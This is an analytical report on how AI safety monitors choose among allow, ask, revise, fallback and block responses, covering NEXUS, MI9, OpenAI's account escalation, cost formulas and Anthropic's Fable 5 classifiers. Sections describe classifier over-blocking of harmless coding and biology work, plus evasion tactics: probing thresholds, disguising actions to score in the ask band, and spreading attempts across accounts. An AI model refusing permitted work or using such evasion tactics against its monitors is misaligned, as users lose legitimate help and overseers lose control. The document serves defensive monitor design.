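Larger samples suggest that much of the disagreement is real. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for prompts of middling to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. The raters' personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. These figures are low partly because the prompts ranged so widely in harmfulness. Safety models predicted people's ratings significantly better when the researchers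 adapted them to the individual rater, so at least some of the disagreement reflects consistent differences between people.

Disagreement between models is also a reasonable sign that a case needs a closer look, though not necessarily from a person. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted image-based requests and responses into five levels according to how three guard models had classified them. On data with known labels, the share of unsafe items rose at each level. When people compared pairs of items two or more levels apart, they agreed with the order 80% of the time and reversed it 6% of the time. For neighbouring levels, the figures were 62% and 16%.

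*CARE* (2026), a monitor for shell commands, uses another model for that closer look. It has a middle verdict, "warn", but no ask level. Fixed rules deny the "warn" commands with the strongest evidence against them, and a language model decides the rest, with instructions to deny uncertain cases. This can resolve doubts about what a command does without interrupting anyone, but it can't establish whether the user wanted the remote branches deleted as well as the local ones.

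## The case for a graded ladder of four or more responses

When a monitor's verdict on an action is uncertain, it can ask a person, but it can also hold the action for a second automatic check, send the plan back to the agent for changes, withdraw one of the agent's tools, or watch the session more closely.

Defenders of a graded ladder argue that the best response depends on how much harm an action could do, how sure the monitor is, whether the damage is reversible, and whether the monitor has flagged the same user or agent before. An agent that proposes to delete `*.tmp` when it needs to remove only two files can correct the command itself by listing those files. Suddenly stopping an agent halfway through converting a database could leave the database unusable. If a user's biology requests have been flagged twenty times this week, the next one deserves more scrutiny than a new user's first.

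Mild responses also make false alarms less disruptive. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 5% of 10,000 harmless actions. Delaying each of those 500 actions by three seconds adds 25 minutes of waiting in total, whereas blocking them interrupts work 500 times.

### How NEXUS chooses among four responses

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can allow a plan, return it to the agent for revision, ask the user to confirm it, or block it. The agent first lists the tool calls it plans to make, and the monitor checks the whole list before any of them runs.

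Nine fixed rules look for problems such as missing permissions, irreversible actions, overspending and wildcards in file operations. A separate inspector searches each call's details for passwords, sensitive file paths and suspicious web addresses. Most findings carry a severity, from low to critical. A simple statistical model then uses nine features of the plan, such as its length and whether it deletes anything, to calculate a risk score from 0 to 1. The developers calibrated the score so that roughly 75% of plans scoring 0.75 should be unsafe.

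NEXUS works down this list and stops at the first match:

1. Two or more critical findings: block.
2. One critical finding and a risk score of at least 0.75: block.
3. One critical finding and a lower score: confirm.
4. Any high-severity finding: confirm.
5. Any medium-severity finding: revise.
6. A risk score of at least 0.70: confirm.
7. Anything else: allow.

A plan whose only fault is a wildcard goes back to the agent, because the wildcard rule has medium severity. If text from an untrusted source prompted a privileged operation, the severity is high and the user has to confirm. A plan with two critical findings is blocked whatever its score, and a plan that broke a rule of medium severity or above can't be approved automatically because of its score.

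Hossain and colleagues call steps 2 and 3 "demotion" because a low score moves a plan with one critical finding from block down to confirm. In their main test, however, the score's measured benefit came from moving plans up from confirm to block. The comparison monitor, which used rules alone, sent plans with one critical finding to the user to confirm. Adding the score moved 35 of the 128 test plans to block, and all 35 should have been blocked.

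### Good detection, poor routing

| Monitor | F1 for detecting unsafe plans | Correct choice among four responses |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Rules alone | 0.949 | 36.7% |
| Risk score alone | 0.549 | 19.5% |
| NEXUS | 0.949 | 64.1% |

NEXUS flagged 97 of the 103 unsafe plans and one of the 25 safe ones. (Those counts imply an F1 of about 0.965, which doesn't quite match the published F1.) It chose the wrong response for 46 plans, including 39 that it had correctly flagged as unsafe.

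A two-way test would have rated the first and third monitors equal, though one chose the right response nearly twice as often. Choosing a response is a separate skill from detecting danger, and a very simple score improved response choice by 27 percentage points.

One objection is that NEXUS still got more than a third of the responses wrong, on synthetic plans built from its developers' own templates. A two-level policy that blocked everything NEXUS flagged might have done better. About 55% of the full dataset is labeled "block", and if the test plans had the same mix, this policy would have matched the labels about 69% of the time. But it would also have blocked all of the roughly 33 plans that needed only a question or a revision, so which policy is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

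Hossain and colleagues assign a penalty to each response: 0 for allow, 0.1 for revise, 0.3 for confirm and 1 for block. But their formula counts an unsafe plan as a safety failure only if the monitor allows it. Asking the user to confirm an unsafe plan therefore scores the same on safety as blocking it and carries a smaller penalty, so if the formula is taken literally, blocking would never score best.

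That assumption matters most in their harder test, which has 200 plans written to avoid the vocabulary of the rules. NEXUS chose the right response for only 43.5% of them, though the paper's detailed breakdown implies 48.5%, which is also low. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 55.5% but took over a second per plan, compared with a fifth of a millisecond for NEXUS. Of the 71 plans that called for a block, NEXUS blocked 30, sent 35 to the user and allowed six. If users rejected only 13.6% of the 35, the rate at which the paid testers mentioned earlier stopped dangerous commands, about 30 would run. NEXUS would then have flagged 92% of the 71 plans, but only about half would have been stopped.

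NEXUS did even worse with the revise response, which was correct for 40 plans but which it never chose. It sent 25 of those plans to the user and let the other 15 run. NEXUS chooses revise only when a plan matches a rule of medium severity, and none of these plans did.

### Restricting an agent by degrees

Stopping an agent can itself do damage. Wang, Singhal and colleagues, in *MI9*, give the example of a trading agent that a monitor shuts down between two trades. If the second trade was meant to offset the risk of the first, the bank is left exposed. MI9, a monitoring framework developed largely at Barclays, has four levels of containment:

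1. **Monitoring:** the agent keeps working, while MI9 collects more data and adds human checks on high-risk decisions.
2. **Planning intervention:** the agent can finish its current task, but can't make new plans or change its goals until someone reviews it.
3. **Tool restriction:** MI9 withdraws some tools or replaces them with safer versions, such as read-only access.
4. **Isolation:** the agent continues in a simulated environment, where its tools return realistic results but change nothing outside.

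Emergency shutdown is still available for critical violations. The first two levels deal with a half-finished trade, but the last two may not. Simulating the second trade leaves the real position as exposed as blocking it would.

MI9 also applies tighter containment to more capable agents for the same violation. It scores each agent from 0 to 3 on 12 capabilities, covering autonomy, adaptability and memory, and combines the scores into an index that sorts agents into four tiers. In one illustrative policy for a top-tier trading agent, MI9 would increase monitoring if the agent strayed more than two standard deviations from its strategy, restrict it if it tried to trade an unauthorised product, and isolate it if a position exceeded 150% of its limit.

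MI9's design is a good argument for gentler ways to stop an agent, but there is little evidence yet that they work. Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, using Google's Gemini models to write the scenarios, generate the monitoring logs and score the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations and stopped 57.8% of attempted violations before they were complete. The better of two comparison systems, which combined general-purpose logging with a policy engine, detected 94.0% and stopped 11.6%. But MI9 also had richer information about the agents' plans and goals, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare its four levels with a plain block, so the test doesn't show whether the gradations help.

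### OpenAI's checks on single requests

OpenAI has widely deployed a graded system for requests about cybersecurity and biology. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If the activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check examines it, then either resumes or blocks it.

Pausing avoids the main weakness of asking the user, because the user doesn't have to do anything. Users who don't want to wait may be able to retry with a faster, less capable model. For a single request, a defender of two levels could fairly say that the pause is only a slow way of reaching allow or block, much like the second stage of Claude Code's classifier. But OpenAI's system also changes how it treats an account over time.

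### Escalation over time

OpenAI tracks accounts because serious misuse usually takes many requests. A novice trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated help with problems, and a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. Missing one request therefore matters less if the system detects the pattern across requests.

Repeated flags can distinguish an attacker from an ordinary user when a single flag can't. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of an ordinary user's requests and 30% of an attacker's, independently each time. Over 50 requests, the ordinary user has less than a one-in-6,000 chance of getting at least five flags, while the attacker is almost certain to get that many. However, a security researcher who tests exploits for a living may be flagged as often as the attacker.

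In June 2026, OpenAI described a temporary step for accounts with many recent flags. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two larger models in the family, could run the additional checks on every request from such an account, even those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. The account-wide checks stopped once recent activity fell below the threshold and the temporary period ended, but new flags could extend that period. By July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* still described the delay but no longer mentioned account-wide checks.

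Developers who build on OpenAI's models face further steps, which OpenAI's *Safety checks* sets out for GPT-5. Together, these documents describe the following responses, though no single product necessarily uses all of them:

| Trigger | Response | What happens next |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One suspicious request | Output waits for a second check | Release or block |
| Many recent flags on an account | Checks on every request | Checks stop after a quieter period |
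| An organisation repeatedly reaches high-risk thresholds | An error and a warning email | OpenAI withdraws access if the requests continue, usually beyond seven days |
| A high-confidence violation by one end user | OpenAI blocks that user's identifier | OpenAI can't currently unblock it |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes intermediate steps that OpenAI can take before it suspends or bans an account. It can monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, prompt the user to apply for a trusted access programme or remove only the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests when a user's account appears high-risk.

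A separate monitor checks whether Astra itself is going beyond what the user wanted. It can pause or end a conversation, and in some products the user can review the agent's actions and resume. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, harmful actions can take effect before it responds.

Hossain and colleagues tested a small version of escalation over time. They wrote 95 sessions that became unsafe only when several steps were considered together. NEXUS caught none of them when it checked each step alone. When it also tracked exposed data, accumulated permissions, repeated unsafe attempts and total cost, it caught all 95 and allowed all 25 harmless sessions. Because the researchers wrote the sessions to match these kinds of risk, the perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy in real use. But the result shows that a monitor without memory can miss a whole class of harm, however many responses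 it has.

The best argument for many levels is that extra checks let the operator act on weak evidence while gathering more. A two-level monitor could also track history, but it could respond to a suspicious pattern only by blocking, which is severe when the pattern may be innocent.

### The cost of running more levels

A monitor with two responses can make two kinds of mistake, one with three can make six, and one with four can make 12. Adding responses therefore makes the shortage of known dangerous actions a bigger problem.

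Defenders can reply that many of the extra mistakes are minor. Asking the user about a plan that only needed revision wastes some of their time, but allowing a plan that should have been blocked could destroy data. An operator can also choose some responses by rule, as NEXUS does with wildcards, instead of adding a threshold to a score. This works only for cases that the rules cover, as the 40 missed revisions show. An operator should remove any response that its monitor never uses correctly.

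Graded systems can also treat similar behaviour differently. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the person who triggered the flags may be the only one to lose access if their organisation gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each end user; otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to resume a task after Astra's monitor pauses it, but the same task stops when it runs through the API, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

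A graded ladder is meant to treat some cases differently. A twentieth suspicious request, for example, should get a stronger response than a first. More levels can also make the jump at each threshold smaller, whereas in a two-level monitor a tiny change in score can turn an allow into a block. None of this justifies treating people differently only because they use different OpenAI products.

OpenAI acknowledges that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" when attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. Its main remedy is to vet professionals in advance. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit with its standard safeguards, and 92% for users approved for a programme called Daybreak Blue. Defenders use these exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. People doing the same work without approval still face the stricter treatment.

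A graded system is also harder to audit, because an auditor needs the account's history, its risk level and the thresholds in force at the time to judge whether the system responded correctly. OpenAI doesn't publish its specific thresholds, which vary by product and change over time. But auditability also depends on how the monitor makes decisions. An auditor can trace every NEXUS decision to a named rule, a finding in the call's details or a threshold, and can recalculate the risk score exactly. That makes NEXUS decisions easier to check than a language model's judgement, even a yes-or-no one.

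### What an attacker can learn

Adding response levels may help attackers. If a monitor can only allow or block, an attacker learns only which side of the threshold a request falls on. If the monitor delays a request and then releases it, the attacker also learns that the request came close to the threshold, and can adjust the wording and try again.

The closest evidence comes from OpenAI, which told its outside testers which stage of its safeguards had blocked each attack. OpenAI says this let them probe likely weak points "far more systematically" than ordinary access would have. Even so, none of the four private testing organisations found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness. The testers also saw much more than a customer does, and OpenAI didn't test a two-level system for comparison. This evidence makes the worry plausible but doesn't show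 how large the effect is.

Escalating responses over time makes this kind of probing harder. An attacker who needs dozens of attempts to find the monitor's threshold may trigger account-wide checks or a ban first. Attackers can respond by spreading their attempts over several accounts, which is why OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from signing up again.

An operator can also conceal some levels. It can monitor an account more closely without notifying the user, who may be unable to tell a refusal under a stricter policy from an ordinary one. But a security researcher who doesn't know that their account has been flagged has no reason to appeal.

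## When an extra level lowers expected cost

Defenders of two levels, three levels and graded ladders disagree about how reliable a middle response such as "ask" is, how costly a false alarm is, whether people distinguish between the levels, and how agents react to being stopped. Only evidence can settle those points. But once an operator has estimated the reliability of the middle response and the cost of a false alarm, they can calculate whether an extra level lowers expected cost.

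### Allow, block or ask

Suppose a monitor estimates that an action has a probability *p* of being harmful. Four other quantities matter:

- *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead.
- *B* is the cost of blocking a harmless action.
- *c* is the cost of asking a person, including the delay.
- *r* is the reviewer's catch rate.

Assume for now that reviewers never reject harmless actions. The expected costs are then:

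- Allow: *pL*
- Block: (1 − *p*)*B*
- Ask: *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*

Allowing and blocking have the same expected cost, *LB*/(*L* + *B*), when *p* = *B*/(*L* + *B*). A two-level monitor should allow actions when *p* is below this value and block them when it is above. The expected cost of a monitor that follows this rule is highest at this value, so a third response can help most there.

Asking is cheaper than allowing when *p* is above *c*/(*rL*), and cheaper than blocking when *p* is below (*B* − *c*)/(*B* + (1 − *r*)*L*). Some values of *p* satisfy both conditions only if

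*c* < *rLB*/(*L* + *B*).

Because *LB*/(*L* + *B*) is always smaller than *B*, a question must cost less than *rB* to be worth asking, however severe the harm. When the potential loss is huge and the reviewer is unreliable, blocking is better than asking.

The formula matches older work on classifiers that can decline to answer. If both kinds of error cost 1 and the reviewer is perfect, *c* must be below 0.5, the same limit that *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) places on the cost of rejection.

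### How good the reviewer has to be

Let *L* be 100, *B* be 5 and *c* be 0.5. If one unit is a minute of someone's time, a harmful action costs 100 minutes, a mistaken block costs five and a question costs 30 seconds. A two-level monitor should block when *p* is above about 0.048. Adding a question changes the picture as follows:

| Reviewer's catch rate | Most a question may cost | Ask when *p* is between | Largest saving per action |
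| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 90% | 4.29 | 0.006 and 0.30 | 3.79 |
| 13.6% | 0.65 | 0.037 and 0.049 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.24 | Never | None |

The lower two rates come from Anthropic's study of paid testers, in which performance fell to about 5% after 50 prompts, according to 9to5Mac. At a catch rate of 13.6%, asking saves at most nine seconds per action, and only for actions that score within a band about one percentage point wide. Below 10.5%, the monitor should never ask.

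A larger potential loss moves the whole band down. If *L* is 1,000 and the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, the monitor should ask only when *p* is between about 0.0006 and 0.043. If a delete command has a 0.05 probability of wiping the user's home directory, it is above that band, so the monitor should block it even though a good reviewer is available.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) derives a robot's choice between executing, asking and refusing from a similar set of costs. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, refusing a clear one costs 4, and asking about a clear one costs 1. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot should ask when the chance that it is unsafe is between about 5% and 60%. This band is wide because the robot decides again after the person replies, and the costs imply that it still refuses 95% of the unsafe instructions that a person confirms. With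 an ordinary approval prompt, the person's answer is usually final. If only 13.6% of unsafe instructions were stopped at that point, the band would disappear.

### Reviewers who reject harmless actions

Real reviewers also make the opposite mistake. If they reject harmless actions with probability *f*, and each such rejection costs *B*, the condition becomes

*c* < (*r* − *f*)*LB*/(*L* + *B*).

A reviewer who rejects harmful and harmless actions equally often therefore provides no benefit. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the band in the worked example disappears once *f* passes about 3%. Claude Code's users rejected 7% of permission prompts, and most prompts probably concerned harmless actions. But some users may have rejected an action because they wanted something else, and those rejections do little harm. With a 90% catch rate, a 7% rate of mistaken rejections would narrow the band only to between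 0.009 and 0.28.

The same formula applies to an automatic second check. Anthropic's published error rates imply that the second stage of Claude Code's classifier blocks about 89% of the overeager actions that the first stage flags, and about 5% of the harmless ones. In the worked example, such a check would be worth having if it cost less than about 4. This supports the graded ladder's automatic checks much more than its practice of asking people questions. However, the 89% figure comes from only 52 overeager actions.

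Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test first. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews Pauker and Kassirer's method for making this choice. A test is useful only between two probabilities of disease, because outside that range neither result would change the decision. One study covered in the review put the range at 8.2% to 97% for stable hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For unstable patients, who have more to lose from a missed diagnosis, it was 0.08% to 23%.

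The review also gives a reason not to set thresholds by intuition. Most physicians said they would treat possible tuberculosis only above a probability of between 20% and 50%, while calculations from the harms and benefits gave a threshold of 2% to 3%. The physicians may have considered factors that the calculations omitted, such as regret at harming a healthy patient. An operator whose preferred thresholds differ this much from the calculated ones should find out what the calculations omit before choosing either set.

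### Adding a fallback

Now suppose the monitor can also send a request to a weaker model, at an expected cost of 1 + 4*p*. The responses then cost:

| Response | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Allow | 0 | 100 |
| Ask, 90% catch rate | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Ask, 13.6% catch rate | 0.5 | 86.9 |
| Fallback | 1 | 5 |
| Block | 5 | 0 |

With the better reviewer, all four responses are useful. The monitor should allow requests up to a *p* of about 0.006, ask up to 0.083, use the fallback up to 0.44 and block above that. With the worse reviewer, asking never has the lowest expected cost. The monitor should allow requests up to about 0.01, then use the fallback up to 0.44.

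On a graph of cost against *p*, each response is a straight line, and a level is useful only if its line is the lowest at some value of *p*. A new level can therefore make an old one redundant. Adding the fallback raises the catch rate a reviewer needs to be worth asking from 10.5% to 48%. The costs of the fallback here are assumptions, and many agent actions have no such option. For example, a weaker model can give a less detailed answer to a biology question, but using one to delete a folder doesn't reduce the effect of the deletion.

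Each level also has to save enough to justify its upkeep. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that a risk classification with too many grades becomes a maintenance burden. With the 13.6% reviewer and no fallback, even 20 questions would save at most three units in total, less than the cost of one mistaken block.

### Two levels against three on river data

An extra level should be compared with the best version of the simpler monitor. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) provides the figures for such a comparison, though from a task unrelated to AI agents. Its classifier uses weather and river data to predict whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. A missed warm day costs 100, a false alarm costs 3 and an expert review costs 1. If the reviewer is perfect, review lowers expected cost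 when the chance of error is above 1% for a predicted safe day or above 33% for a predicted warm day.

Fully automatic prediction with the ordinary 50% threshold cost about 2.6 per day. Adjusting the threshold to reflect the costs, still without review, reduced this to 0.596. The best policy with a perfect reviewer cost 0.416 and sent 31% of days for review. About nine-tenths of the total saving came from adjusting the two-level threshold.

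Imperfect reviewers could easily cancel the remaining savings. Another review policy cost 0.567 with a perfect reviewer but 1.563 with simulated reviewers who were right 70% of the time, even after adjusting for their errors. The higher figure is more than twice the cost of the well-set automatic threshold. The exact proportions won't carry over to agent monitoring, because more than half of the test days were warm, whereas harmful agent actions are rare. But a designer who compares an ask level with a badly tuned allow-or-block monitor will probably credit the reviewer with savings that a better threshold would have produced.

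### A yes-or-no classifier can use only two responses

Take the earlier monitor that raises 109 alarms in 10,000 actions, nine of them real. A flagged action has a *p* of about 0.083, and an unflagged one has a *p* of about 0.0001. At the costs above, the monitor should allow every unflagged action. Its options for the flagged ones, leaving out the fallback, are:

| Response to all 109 alarms | Total expected cost |
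| :- | :- |
| Allow | 900 |
| Ask, 13.6% catch rate | 832 |
| Block | 500 |
| Ask, 90% catch rate | 145 |

Because the monitor doesn't distinguish among flagged actions, the operator needs only one response to them. The operator should ask the reviewer about every flagged action if the reviewer is good, and block every one if the reviewer is poor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an even simpler case, in which every action has the same expected harm. In that case, if errors don't compound, reviewing either everything or nothing has the lowest expected cost.

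Claude Code's two stages sort actions into three groups, but at these costs the operator still needs only two responses. Of the roughly 810 actions that the first stage flags and the second clears, about one is harmful. Asking about one of these actions would cost 0.5, while allowing it has an expected loss of about 0.12, so the operator should allow them all. The actions that both stages flag have a *p* of about 0.17, so the operator should either ask about all of them or block all of them, depending on the reviewer. More responses become useful if the monitor also estimates how severe the harm could be, because *L* then differs between actions.

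Derner shows how a coarse score can make well-designed thresholds ineffective. One version of the robot's monitor had a language model classify each instruction ten times and counted the votes. Depending on the model and its settings, all ten votes agreed on 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions. The monitor therefore either executed nearly all instructions with ten "clear" votes or asked about nearly all of them, depending on how often such votes had been wrong during calibration.

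For two of the six model set-ups, this version never executed a clear instruction. In two new settings, one of them asked about all 42 instructions that had received ten "clear" votes, although all 42 were clear. A slightly lower estimate of how often unanimous votes were wrong would have cut its average cost from 0.271 to 0.039. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk largely solved the problem, and reduced the average cost across the six set-ups from 0.372 to 0.277 on household instructions.

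### Scores that don't mean what they appear to mean

The thresholds also assume calibrated scores, meaning, for example, that 5% of the actions that score 0.05 are harmful. If the monitor instead scores those actions 0.001, it will allow them at an expected cost of 5 each, when asking a good reviewer would have cost 1.

Many guard models are badly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that several widely used models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, and that even the better-calibrated ones were off by more than ten percentage points on average. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on unfamiliar kinds of input, such as records of agents' actions. Every public guard model they tested had an average gap of more than 30 points between confidence and accuracy on at least one benchmark.

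Calibration matters more when the monitor has a middle level. Pham and colleagues trained a small guard model with and without a step that penalised misplaced confidence. The step hardly changed how accurately the model separated safe from unsafe cases, but it cut the share of cases too uncertain to decide automatically from 58–66% to 22–27%. The uncalibrated version was more accurate on the cases it did decide. Still, the extra training would have barely helped a two-level monitor, whereas it would have more than halved the number of cases a three-level monitor sent to people.

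Even the calibrated model was off by six to ten percentage points on average, far more than the 0.6% threshold itself. Checking such a low threshold also requires a lot of data, because 1,000 actions with a true risk of 0.6% would include only about six harmful ones. Yu and colleagues had this problem with their 1% threshold. Their learned estimator ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, but it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31% and cost more overall.

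Replacing the model behind a monitor can change where every threshold should be set. Yang found that Claude models were well calibrated as judges of agent actions, while a GPT model raised too many alarms on ambiguous actions and needed a stricter threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studied eight language models deciding whether to act on their own predictions or pass them to a person. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Telling one small model that an error cost four times as much as a referral raised its share of correct choices only from 62% to 64%, and adding extended reasoning raised it to 79%. The eight models were mostly small or older and were judging their own work, so a current model acting as a separate monitor may do better.

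Errors in a monitor's scores can also go unnoticed. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, point out that a system gets no feedback on answers it accepts without review. If its scores for one kind of case are too optimistic, it stops sending those cases to experts, and the scores are never corrected. Their method assumes the worst about uncertain cases until it has enough expert answers. Some cases are therefore worth sending to reviewers to improve the monitor's scores, but only if the reviewers answer correctly, as the experts in the paper's model always do.

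### Reviewers with limited time and attention

So far *c* and *r* have been fixed, but both can get worse as prompts accumulate. Saketos and colleagues include the delay each question causes for later ones in the cost of asking, so the best threshold depends on queue length. If each waiting prompt adds 0.1 to *c* in the worked example, asking stops being worthwhile once two prompts are waiting at a 13.6% catch rate, or 38 at a 90% catch rate. Once the queue reaches that limit, the monitor should go back to allowing the less risky actions and blocking the others.

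One person may also supervise several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that no rule applied to each agent separately can always choose the best question to answer next. An agent with other work to do can ask early, since it can carry on while it waits. In 864 synthetic cases, the paper's method for coordinating questions reduced costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules.

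Reviewers' accuracy can change during a shift, too. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models reviewers who improve as they warm up and then tire. One simulated reviewer starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. A monitor with a fixed threshold would send this reviewer the same cases throughout the shift. The researchers based these curves on psychological studies of fatigue and didn't measure how people respond to approval prompts.

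If reviewers tire, each question makes them less likely to catch later harmful actions. Suppose one question lowers the catch rate on the next 50 by a tenth of a percentage point, and four of those 50 concern harmful actions. The extra expected loss is 0.4, which raises the cost of the question from 0.5 to 0.9. That is too high to justify asking a reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate.

An operator can limit the number of prompts instead of asking whenever *p* falls within the band. Yu and colleagues prove that when only *k* cases can be reviewed, the best choice is the *k* with the largest expected savings, and that each additional review saves no more than the one before. In the worked example, the savings are largest near a *p* of 0.048, where allowing and blocking have the same expected cost. Reviewers should therefore see the actions closest to that value, while the monitor blocks the highest-scoring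 actions without asking. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, assigned fraud cases using both error costs and workload limits, and cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average in tests with simulated analysts.

### Attackers who aim for the middle

The model treats *p* as a fixed property of an action, but an attacker can change how an action scores. Assuming reviewers catch 90% of harmful actions, the three-level monitor without a fallback blocks only actions that score above 0.30, while the two-level monitor blocks those above 0.048. If an attacker disguises a harmful action so that it scores 0.2, the two-level monitor would block it, but the three-level monitor would send it to a reviewer. If that reviewer catches only 13.6% of harmful actions instead of the assumed 90%, 86% of these attacks will succeed.

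Once attackers do this, the scores become misleading. If half of the actions that score 0.2 are disguised attacks and the rest are as risky as they appear, the true *p* for the group is 0.6, and the monitor should block them all. Calibration on past data won't reveal this until the attacks have begun.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend a guard that is separate from the agent and sees only a narrow context, much like Claude Code's classifier. An operator can also use fixed rules for the most damaging actions and questions only where a wrong answer would do limited damage.

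The model also leaves out the value of the missing information that a person's answer can supply. For example, Derner's robot may hear "put a bolt in tray 1" in a workshop with three types of bolt. Refusing is never the best response if the only doubt is whether the instruction is clear or ambiguous. A tired reviewer can approve a deletion without reading the prompt, but a prompt that asks which bolt to use is harder to answer without reading it.

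## What a false alarm costs under a refusal, a partial answer and a weaker model

The worked example assumed that every false alarm of a given kind does the same harm. In practice, the harm depends on what the user was trying to do and what they get instead. Suppose a nursing student asks an AI model how a virus enters a cell, and a monitor wrongly flags the question. If the model refuses, the student has to reword the question or look elsewhere. A partial answer might omit laboratory detail but explain the mechanism, which is probably all the student wanted. A fallback to a weaker model would probably serve the student just as well, since a weaker model can answer a textbook question. A virologist with a hard research problem would get little from the partial answer and might get a wrong answer from the weaker model.

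### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of trusted organisations because of its hacking skills. To make Fable 5 safe for general use, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (extracting Claude's abilities to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

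Anthropic knew that many of the flagged requests would be harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin". The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. They also block requests that have only a small chance of being harmful. The margin reduces how many harmful requests get through. It also means that an attacker who finds a small gap in the classifier may reach only the low-risk requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

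Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but with Fable 5 it set the margin so wide that most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. Biologists already had Opus 4.8, so the broad classifier left them no worse off than a delay would have, and everyone else got the new model sooner.

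At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure counts sessions, not queries, and includes correct flags as well as false alarms. If every session had 20 queries and each query was equally likely to trigger a flag, a 5% session rate would mean about one flagged query in 390. But flags cluster by subject, so a security researcher might see a fallback in most sessions while a novelist might never see one.

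### Five months of revisions

Complaints began immediately. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI cofounder who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said the prompts were designed to support defensive work. Anthropic also concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked out of caution.

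Anthropic tightened the classifier anyway for Fable 5's return on July 1. The new version blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic warned that it would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account of the risk, the stricter classifier added little protection against serious attacks, though it may have helped to get the model back on the market.

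Antipov (2026) reported on July 4, in *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* ("They expected a breakthrough and got censorship"), that the model was blocking programmers' requests that posed no real threat. According to *False Positives*, an article on the news site it-daily, words such as "security", "unsafe" or "hook" in a prompt or project file could trigger a block or a fallback. "Hook" is an ordinary programming term, and Claude Code uses it for its own checking programs. The false alarms therefore affected people whose work had nothing to do with hacking.

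In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In testing, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model. Fable 5 could now help with lab results, symptoms and clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

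Anthropic announced further reductions with new models, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) and Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported. The published figures count different things:

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
| :- | :- | :- |
| June | Safeguards trigger in under 5% | Sessions |
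| August | Biology down about 85% | Fallbacks in testing across Anthropic's products |
| September | Cybersecurity down roughly 60% for some users | Interventions per session |
| November | Down about 55% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | Blocks in early testing |

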